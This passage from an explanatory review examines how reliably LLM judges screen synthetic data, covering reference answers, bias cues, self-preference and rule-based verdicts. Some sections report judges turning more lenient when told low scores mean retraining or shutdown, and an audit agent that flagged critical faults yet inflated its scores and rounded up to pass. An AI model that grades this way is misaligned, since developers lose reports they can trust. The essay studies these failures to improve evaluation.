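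The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%, and Castellani and colleagues describe nine of the 18 errors as merely too strict. Most of the cases tested whether the judge would pass good responses, because 498 had a known correct response and the simulator had got about 98% of those right. The other 200 were stress tests, many with a deliberate mismatch between request and response. Judging by the design, 130 to 150 of these had bad responses. The judge passed none of them, so its TNR is probably at least 98%.

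The result is impressive, but the developers had refined the prompt on hand-made examples until the judge reliably caught each type of error, and the stress tests then used similar types. The tests show that a judge can be prompted to catch faults its developers have anticipated, but they provide less evidence about whether it catches other faults.

An LLM judge of legal answers was also strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and then graded its own answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also graded the answers and largely agreed with each other. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. The human graders considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge had a TPR of 85%, a TNR of 97% and a J of 0.82. Used as a filter, it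 would have cut the share of wrong answers from 28% to 1.4%.

GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so if judges miss the errors they share with the model they grade, it should have passed many bad ones. The official answers probably prevented this by giving the judge an independent reference. But they also caused many of the wrongful rejections, because the judge tended to mark down answers that were more detailed than a short official reply. The human annotators in *Judging the Judges* had instructions to accept extra information unless it was wrong and to reject answers that were too vague. GPT-4o was prompted only to judge whether the answer was correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official one.

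*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for factual questions. Judging 624 answers against references produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, mostly because the references did not list every correct answer. Strict errors do little harm when a developer has plenty of spare candidates, but they could bias the dataset toward answers that resemble the references.

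### The same judge with and without the answer

Castellani's judge and Jain's validators differed in task, model and prompt, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) kept the answers and judges the same and changed only what the judges could see.

The experiment used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which have a large experimental literature. Some questions asked for a single value from one paper, and others asked for a median or a trend across many. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B, an open model, answered every question in six set-ups: from memory, with four kinds of text search, and with text search plus access to the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct.

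The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and two small open models. They graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, they had the computed answer and a rule for how close to it an answer had to be. In the second, they had the passages and database queries behind each answer. In the third, they had only the question and the answer.

| Judge | What it saw besides question and answer | TPR | TNR | J |
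|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 91.1% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 83.4% | 89.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 69.9% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 92.7% | 83.0% | 0.76 |
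| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 55.5% | 74.4% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.20 |

All three judges became much worse without the correct answer, but in different ways. Opus mostly became too strict, rejecting 31% of the correct answers and passing only 11% of the wrong ones, whereas Qwen3-8B passed 58% of the wrong answers. This difference supports the earlier point that missing information does not by itself make a judge lenient.

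The retrieved passages did not help Opus overall and helped the small models only a little. A judge that sees at most eight passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of papers. Opus did hardly better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over time when it was not given the correct answer.

Even Opus passed 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from the database, compared with only 6–11% of those from the text-search systems. It therefore estimated that 66.4% of the database answers were correct, when the true figure was 52.6%. The wrong database answers were probably more plausible, since a query can run without an error message and still be slightly wrong. When Opus was given the queries, it found some that computed a mean instead of a median and others that mixed up different cell materials. Its false-pass rate fell to 26.0% with the queries and to 0.8% with the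 correct answer.

Plausible errors were also hard to catch in answers to questions about a single paper. Opus passed 35% of the wrong answers when it had no material and 30% when it had the retrieved passages. A solar-cell paper usually reports results for several devices, so a wrong answer can give a real measurement from a different device.

The small judges did worst on the answers that Qwen3-14B wrote from memory. Only 4.2% of these were correct, but Qwen3-14B passed 67.9% of the wrong ones and Qwen3-8B passed 91.3%. Both judges ranked this set-up best of the six. Shared errors may be part of the reason, since one judge wrote the answers and the other belongs to the same model family.

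The overall pass rate could be close to correct even when many individual verdicts were wrong. With the retrieved material, Opus passed 20.8% of the answers, and 20.4% were correct. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and passed a similar number of wrong ones.

### Gold answers, explicit criteria and obvious defects

Han and colleagues' comparison is strong evidence that a judge improves when it is given a gold answer, meaning an answer known to be correct. But Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference does harm when it is just one of many acceptable outputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares small, fast grading models with LLM judges, reports an example. On questions about following precise instructions, one of the small models was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

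The reference also has to be right. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values a model passes to software tools. On two benchmarks, changing only the correct value in the reference to a wrong one raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points and lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points.

Judges do not always follow a reference so closely. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges factual questions with deliberately false reference answers and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The two results are compatible if judges rely on the reference mainly when they have not learned an answer in training. They would then follow a reference more closely for a tool setting from somebody else's software than for a well-known fact.

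These limits matter for synthetic data because new questions seldom come with independent answers, and stories and essays have no single correct version. The generator's own answer is a poor substitute for an independent one because it may contain the same mistake as the document. The corrected programs in Jain and colleagues' prompt had this weakness.

The evidence for explicit criteria is less direct, because none of these studies varied only the criteria. The tool judge had a written specification, and Zhu's ten-point checklists, described earlier, also produced scores close to the true ones. But "is this the correct median?" is also an explicit criterion, and Opus could not apply it without the data. Criteria probably help most when the judge can check them against material in its prompt. The tool judge had everything it needed for a verdict in the specification, the request and the response.

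The coding tasks show that a judge may fail even when the relevant material is in its prompt. The prompt included both the task description and the function, but the judge had to work out what the code would do. Crupi and colleagues developed their prompts on toy cases, such as a function that multiplied two numbers when the description asked for their sum, but judges given these prompts still often failed on realistic functions. Success with obvious planted defects may therefore be weak evidence that a judge will catch the errors a good generator makes.

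Newer models should be better at finding faults that take reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, GPT-5.6 scores about 93% with reasoning and 84% without it, and Claude Opus scores about 95%. The TNRs from Jain and colleagues may therefore be too low for current judges, since their newest validators date from 2025. But choosing between two answers is easier than grading one alone, and better reasoning can't supply missing facts. Han and colleagues' results with Opus 5.5 suggest that false passes will persist longest among plausible errors that the judge can't check.

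## Experiments that change the cues and hold quality fixed

Jain and colleagues showed that judges pass most bad comments, but their test could not show why. An audit of lenient peer reviews by LLMs would have the same limit. To find out whether a cue causes approval, researchers give a judge the same text with and without the cue and compare the verdicts. Each text is its own control, so its quality cannot explain a difference.

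Correlations in ordinary data are weaker evidence than these experiments. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined formatting in a French arena where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes could not show whether adjusting the ratings for formatting removes a bias or a real sign of quality, because stronger models may also structure their answers more clearly.

Holding quality fixed is easy when the cue is a note outside the text, and harder when researchers have to rewrite the text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested seven cues. Four were notes before or after the answer, and one added citation markers. The other two changed the wording, so six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with their originals to check whether the edits had lowered quality.

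A cue that raises the pass rates of good and bad documents equally makes the judge more lenient but leaves Youden's J unchanged. J falls when the cue raises the pass rate of bad documents more than that of good ones, or when only the bad documents contain it.

### Statements about the consequences of a verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair et al., 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when a low score would have consequences for the model being evaluated. Three open models marked each of 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added, respectively, that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, and that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

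The largest shift occurred on borderline responses, such as one that explained which household chemicals react with each other but left out the safety warnings. A 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of these responses unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment.

Most shifts were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each combination of judge and prompt on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but the averages from their detailed results for the same benchmarks are only 0.3 to 2.6 points. All nine averages show more lenient judging, but some individual results do not. For example, Qwen2.5-72B either stayed the same or became slightly stricter on WildGuard's borderline responses. The researchers count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including ten that showed no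 change.

Averaged over the judges, prompts and two benchmarks, the share of borderline and harmful responses that the judges caught fell by 2.6 points, so the false-pass rate rose by the same amount. The share of safe responses that they wrongly flagged fell by 0.6 points, so J (the first share minus the second) fell by about 0.02.

This is small compared with the judges' errors without the cue. Under the baseline prompt, they passed about 62% of the borderline responses. Jain and colleagues' validators typically had a TNR of 25%, and removing a cue as strong as the one behind the 9.8-point drop would raise that only to about 35%. The researchers labelled responses by how they had generated them, so some borderline responses may be harmless and the 62% may overstate the false passes. The shifts do not depend on those labels.

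It is also unclear which part of the prompt caused the shifts. Gupta and colleagues had expected the mention of deployment to make judges stricter, since passing a harmful model would then affect millions of people, but it mostly made them more lenient. All three longer prompts contained a notice headed "important context", while the baseline had no notice. A control prompt with a neutral notice would show whether the stated consequences mattered.

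The researchers also ran a keyword search on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, and they could run it on only one judge. The absence of matches is also surprising, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear occasionally in reasoning about harmful content. The search may not have worked as intended.

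### Author labels and earlier scores

Labels on the answers can have much larger effects. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o judged which of two answers to everyday factual questions was better. When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, it picked the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it picked the first only 42% of the time.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six judges and more kinds of label. On short stories, the date label shifted choices by 9 to 71 points, depending on the judge. A label describing the author as educated or uneducated shifted them by 8 to 74 points. Labels for gender and ethnicity shifted choices on the stories by at most 8 points, in no consistent direction. Each test used only 100 pairs, so shifts this small could be due to chance.

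Some of these labels may be informative. For example, a factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, although this is a poor reason to prefer a newer story. The judges' written reasons seldom showed whether they had used the label. On average, they mentioned it in 10% of cases for factual answers and 2% for stories, but Qwen3-235B named the education label in 76% of its reasons on the factual questions.

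A score from an earlier round can make a judge too strict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) collected 185,271 valid judgments from eight judges that repeatedly scored 20 fixed texts. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score that was always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5.

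This note lowered the average score from seven of the eight judges. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 points for GPT-4.1, but did not change detectably for two Llama models. The researchers had selected texts of moderate to good quality, so many of the additional rejections were probably mistakes. The note affected code reviews least.

The exact value of the earlier score seemed to matter little. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.0 without the note and about 4.4 with it, but its probability of answering "4" was almost the same for earlier scores from 1.0 to 3.9. The note also contained the attempt number, which may have caused some or all of the drop.

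The same study included real messages with human labels, from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. On 219 messages, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time without an earlier label and 68.5% of the time when the prompt contained a wrong one. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to disregard such information, its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But a similar instruction did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. The note lowered the score by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it.

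In a pipeline with retries, leaving failed scores in the judge's prompt could therefore offset some of the false passes that build up over repeated attempts, because it would make the judge stricter, but that strictness would also apply to good revisions. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only scores below the pass mark, so their results don't show whether a high earlier score causes false passes.

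### Length, layout and other features of the answer

The cues most common in synthetic data are part of the text. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests how 12 cues affect 18 judges. It starts with pairs of answers where people preferred one answer to the other. For most style cues, a language model adds the cue to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. Other cues leave the answers unchanged. For example, the benchmark tells the judge that most people prefer the worse answer, or swaps the order of the two.

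A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks the rewritten pairs, and the benchmark keeps only those in which Gemini still prefers the better answer. This removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better. But Gemini is also an LLM judge, so the check may also remove the pairs in which the cue was most misleading.

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = choices that were right without the cue and wrong with it ÷ choices that were right without the cue

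Looking only at choices that were originally right prevents a judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as bias. The last column below gives the net loss of accuracy, which also accounts for choices that changed from wrong to right.

| Judge | Length | Layout | Majority claim | Order | BSR, all 12 cues | Net accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
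| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 points |

Zhou and colleagues single out length, layout and order as the most persistent problems. Strong judges were less sensitive overall, but attractive formatting on the worse answer still reversed more than a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices. Models trained specifically as judges were no less sensitive, and one of them, Prometheus-7B, had the highest overall rate, at 42.4%.

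The rate overstates the damage for judges that often change their choices. Across all the cues, Claude changed 384 choices from right to wrong. It also changed 291 from wrong to right, or 40% of the choices it had originally got wrong, although the cues were designed to favour the wrong answer. Many of its changes were probably on close calls, where any change to the prompt could have switched the choice in either direction. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 choices from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

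The results for gender and race are harder to interpret. The benchmark tests these cues by starting the better answer with a statement such as "I am a woman". A judge could reasonably penalize the answer because the statement is irrelevant, whatever identity it mentions.

Style has less influence when one answer contains a clear error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with answers containing a planted error, and produced plain, formal and padded versions of each of 2,092 pairs. Padding roughly doubled the length of the flawed answer. Most of the seven judges still scored above 90% on most measures, even though the style and length tests required them to be right on both versions of a pair.

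Judges differed widely only on harder pairs. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the best judge at resisting padding scored 74 points higher than the worst. Selecting pairs that judges had got wrong exaggerates such differences. But a cue should matter most when the judge is already unsure, and the borderline responses in Gupta and colleagues' experiment follow the same pattern. A good generator's errors are often hard to see, so cues may do more harm in a synthetic dataset than in a test with obvious defects.

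*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a more extreme weakness in the judges that supply rewards during model training. These judges can pass superficial answers that have almost no content.

### Material that is both a cue and evidence

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges pass or reject the same answers with and without the generator's reasoning. Adding the reasoning could legitimately change a verdict by exposing a mistake, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

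In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Qwen3-8B as judge passed 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went the other way, from 43.0% to 18.8%. The published error counts also give each judge's TPR and TNR:

| Judge | Reasoning shown | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 14% | 0.10 |
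| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 91% | 55% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 75% | 77% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 71% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 92% | 0.48 |

When its prompt included the reasoning, Qwen3-8B approved almost everything. This effect is as large as the failures in the accuracy tests. Shared errors may explain part of it, since Qwen3-8B had written the reasoning itself, but Llama and GLM judges also became more lenient.

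Claude passed far fewer wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Its J fell, but its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong, so the extra rejections were mostly correct. A developer with spare candidates might still prefer the stricter setting, because 31% of the retained answers would be wrong instead of 51%.

Tu and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of fluency and factual content. They made the reasoning less coherent by inserting true but irrelevant statements, and nearly all the judges rejected more answers. Inserting false statements in the same places increased rejections further. Both fluency and factual content therefore affected the verdicts, although a judge could reasonably treat irrelevant reasoning as a warning sign. When DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the answers, seeing its reasoning made every judge, including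 the strong ones, more likely to pass wrong answers.

A reference record can have a similar effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. An answer was wrong if it cited an RFC that a newer one had already replaced. The researchers showed the judges the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new RFCs, but removed any sentence that stated the replacement.

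In some conditions, the judges also saw a line from a record of replaced documents. The researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, so its lines described those 24 documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong citations to these documents each judge caught. The researchers counted a catch only when the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

| Judge | Texts only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | Line marked as an unverified note | "In force" plus a warning that the record is incomplete |
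|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and the same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The accurate wording "no replacement recorded" barely helped. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. When the researchers added a reply option for conflicts between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges used it rarely or never. Gemini may therefore have passed some errors without comment because the original reply format had no place to report a conflict.

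Following the record is often sensible. With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations and raised fewer false alarms. Whether an incomplete record helps depends on how much it covers. Gemini caught 43 of the 48 from the texts alone. If it catches every wrong citation listed in the record and only 1 in 24 of those missing from it, the record has to cover about 89% of the wrong citations before Gemini catches more with it than without it. For Claude, the same calculation gives about 63%.

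Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms. Of 48 older documents that were still valid, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 when it had only the texts, none when it had the incomplete record, and 8 again when it was warned. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the texts again rather than weigh them against the record. It may have worked better than Kapetanovic and colleagues' instruction because it named a specific defect that the judges could check.

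### Judges related to the generator

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

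For two students and the two judges that had supplied their training data, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives student i. The bias in favour of student i is

[W(i, i) − A(i)] ÷ A(i), where A(i) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] ÷ 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student 38%.

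Li and colleagues distinguished several ways in which a judge can be related to the model that generated the data, and measured each with GPT and Gemini models:

| Relation between judge and generator | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

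The effect was small or absent when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, with scores between −0.1% and 1.7%, even though each judge had generated its own student's training data.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so the preference does not seem to depend on knowing who wrote the text. The bias is a different problem from shared false beliefs, and it was smallest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer.

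The score compares judges only with each other, so it cannot show which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 on answer pairs with human preferences, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but a prompt aimed at the bias did not reduce it.

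These experiments compared answers from different models. If a dataset comes from a single generator, a bias toward that generator's style might only make the judge more lenient. The bias would do more harm in a dataset from several generators, where the judge could favour a weak document from a related model over a better one from an unrelated model.

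## Experiments in which judges note a defect and approve anyway

A judge may approve a bad document because it never noticed the fault. When the judges that Shah and colleagues tested passed a wrong citation, for example, they usually did so without comment. In other cases, the judge describes the fault in its notes and approves the document anyway. More source material won't help a judge that has already found the fault, but a program that sets the verdict from the judge's notes might.

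### Ruling against listed counterevidence

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies judges that check claims against evidence. A judge could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. Human annotators had collected the evidence, so the judge had evidence for both sides whenever the dataset labelled a claim as conflicting.

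On 150 such claims, four judges picked a side 21% to 48% of the time. When the prompt only named and briefly defined the four verdicts, they did so 59% to 64% of the time.

Xu then ran a two-stage version to find out whether the judges had noticed the evidence on the other side. In the first stage, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, and the prompt did not mention verdicts. In the second, the same model received the claim, the evidence and its own list in a new conversation, and gave a verdict under the original instructions.

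| Judge | Conflicting claims | Picked a side | Had listed evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 150 | 27 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 149 | 33 | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | 58 | 27 of 58 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 148 | 37 | 13 of 37 (35%) |

The judges therefore ruled against evidence they had written down on 9% to 18% of the conflicting claims. These lists had a median of two opposing items. In the remaining one-sided rulings, the judge listed nothing for the other side, so it had overlooked or misread that evidence. Every judge made both errors, but the two open models overlooked evidence more often than they ruled against evidence they had listed.

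Writing the list helped three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Much of its improvement therefore came from answering "conflicting" more often in general. gpt-oss-120b picked a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without wrongly calling more one-sided claims conflicting.

Xu also asked the judges, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence contained substantial material on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had originally picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where picking a side was correct, these two judges said yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check on this test. Because the question points to the conflict, this test measures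 what a judge can recognise when asked, while the two-stage test measures what it did with its own list in the prompt.

A judge can reasonably rule against some of the evidence. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset labels the claim as conflicting, though many readers would accept "refuted". When two reviewers relabelled 20 claims, one found three that were truly conflicting and the other found two, with no overlap. The table's rates depend on the dataset's labels, so they may overstate the problem. They also include "refuted" verdicts, which would be wrongful rejections in a data filter.

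The model's verdict probabilities did not reveal the ignored evidence either. In a run where gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, it gave the chosen verdict a probability of almost 1. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely continuations in any of the 57 cases where it had wrongly picked a side. Averaging over probabilities, which helped in Girrbach and colleagues' experiments, would have made no difference here.

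### Severe findings and passing scores

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in an LLM agent that audits research. They converted 23 machine-learning papers into structured packages containing claims, experiments, code, results and a record of failed attempts. They then planted five faults in each package and had the agent audit it. The agent scored six aspects from 1 to 5, listed its findings with a severity for each, and gave an overall grade.

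One planted fault was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own record listed as a dead end. The auditor flagged it in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. The rubric required a score of 1 or 2 for the affected aspect in such cases, but the auditor gave a 3 or 4 in all 22. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

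Calculating the mean in code would eliminate the rounding. The inflated aspect scores are a deeper problem, because the auditor did not apply the rubric to its own finding. Liu and colleagues set no correct grade for the packages, but acceptance is hard to defend when each contains five planted faults. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), LLM reviewers of fabricated papers similarly often flagged integrity problems but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

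When an overall score drops only slightly, mostly because of averaging, a judge can appear to have noted a defect and approved anyway. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026), seven models assessed 456 Java methods, each presented in four parts: the code, the line declaring its inputs and outputs, the documentation, and the beginning of a test. The models scored each part and the whole from 0 to 1.

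When Ulfat and colleagues deleted most of the documentation, the documentation score fell by 0.300 to 0.463 while the code score moved by less than 0.020, so the models had located the damage. Their overall scores fell by only 0.109 to 0.155, which the researchers interpret as a partial response. But if the other three scores had stayed the same, a plain average of the four would have fallen by just 0.075 to 0.116. The models therefore gave the documentation somewhat more than equal weight. The result is better evidence that an overall score can hide a serious fault in one part than that the models left the fault out of their overall scores.

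The same models also ranked the four parts by reliability. When the researchers planted bugs in the code, no model consistently ranked the code lower, and the correlation between the models' rankings and the true location of the fault was at most 0.10. Ulfat and colleagues conclude that models may report a mismatch and still trust the faulty code. The models also missed many of these bugs, which probably explains part of the low correlation.

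### Computing the verdict from the findings

Liu and colleagues propose that the model should only produce findings and that a fixed rule should compute the verdict, though how well this works depends on the rule.

Suppose a judge scores synthetic exam answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and layout, and an answer needs an average of 4 to pass. One answer gives the wrong legal deadline. The judge records this as a critical error but gives accuracy a 3 and everything else a 5, so the answer passes with an average of 4.5. A program could enforce the rubric by lowering accuracy to 1 after any critical accuracy finding, but the answer would still pass with an average of 4 because the three high scores make up for the low one. A veto would reject any answer with a critical finding, whatever its average.

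The table applies the three rules to different findings, with the judge's scores unchanged:

| What the judge records | Average as scored | Average with accuracy lowered | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline, critical | 4.5, pass | 4.0, pass | Reject |
| Wrong deadline, minor | 4.5, pass | 4.5, pass | Pass |
| Nothing, although the deadline is wrong | 4.5, pass | 4.5, pass | Pass |
| Critical error in a deadline that is right | 4.5, pass | 4.0, pass | Reject |

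The veto corrects the first case but not the next two. In the last case, it rejects a good answer that would have passed on the judge's own scores.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter rule to check whether AI customer-service agents follow required procedures, such as telling a bank customer where to send a written complaint. An LLM judge goes through a checklist, and the whole conversation fails if any item fails, so severity labels cannot affect the verdict.

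An expert also reviewed 120 of these conversations. The published rates imply that the judge passed 33 of them and the expert 27, with 23 in common. That gives a TPR of 85%, a TNR of 89% and a J of 0.74, which is better than most judges achieve without a reference answer. But 10 of the judge's 33 approvals were false passes. Since any failed item forces a rejection, the judge presumably missed the violations in these ten conversations or did not count them as violations. Yu and colleagues had used the same conversations to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. They did not test the judge without the forced-rejection rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

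Choi (2026), in *MARS*, did make that kind of comparison, for malware detection. Six models received identical information about 1,195 programs. In one condition, the model labelled each program directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a formula computed the label:

score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

For example, a sign that a program installs itself permanently has a weight of 2.0, which is multiplied by 1.25 at severity 4, so the claim adds 2.5. A suspicious web address at severity 2 adds 1.0 × 0.75, or 0.75. A trusted signature at severity 3 subtracts 1.5. The total is 1.75, which is below the alarm threshold of 2.575 that Choi set for one of the models, so the formula labels the program benign. As with the average in the exam example, the reassuring signature has offset a serious finding.

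Direct labels were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Treating malicious programs as the bad items gives these averages:

| Programs | Who sets the label | Malicious flagged (TNR) | Benign passed (TPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Model | 90.8% | 93.9% | 0.85 |
| Windows | Formula | 80.2% | 77.7% | 0.58 |
| Linux | Model | 82.6% | 99.3% | 0.82 |
| Linux | Formula | 67.7% | 97.3% | 0.65 |

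Direct labels stayed ahead even when Choi used the correct answers to pick the best threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the gap. Choi set the weights by hand, which may explain part of it. The result counts against this formula and this list of categories, and a veto might have done better. It also shows that a model's direct judgment can contain useful information that a list of findings loses.

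In Xu's experiments, a separate model split each claim into parts and labelled the evidence for each part, and a fixed rule combined the labels into a verdict. On claims with one-sided evidence, the rule was 39% accurate, compared with 78% for a panel of three judges. The rule could not distinguish a claim's main point from a side detail. When Xu used the labels to veto the panel's verdicts, this withdrew 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided rulings on conflicting claims, but also 13 of its 78 correct rulings on the others.

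A fixed rule therefore looks more useful as a check on the model's verdict than as a replacement for it. A developer could keep the verdict and have a program overturn only approvals that contradict a critical finding. This can only add rejections, so it suits a developer with spare candidates. Storing the findings also meant that Choi could apply a revised formula to old claims without running the models again, even for two models that their provider had withdrawn.

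### Errors in the findings themselves

A veto can act only on faults that the judge finds and labels as serious. If wrongly reported critical faults are rare, then

TNR = share of bad documents whose fault the judge finds × share of those faults it labels critical

A judge that finds the fault in 60% of bad documents and labels 70% of those faults critical would have a true negative rate (TNR) of 42%, however carefully the developer designs the rule.

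Liu and colleagues' auditor illustrates the first factor. It found every planted fault of three kinds, but only 5 of 23 experiments that referred to a nonexistent claim. The auditor worked through the claims one by one, so it rarely considered experiments without a real claim. Liu and colleagues suggest using ordinary code for this check, since it can compare the full lists of claims and experiments.

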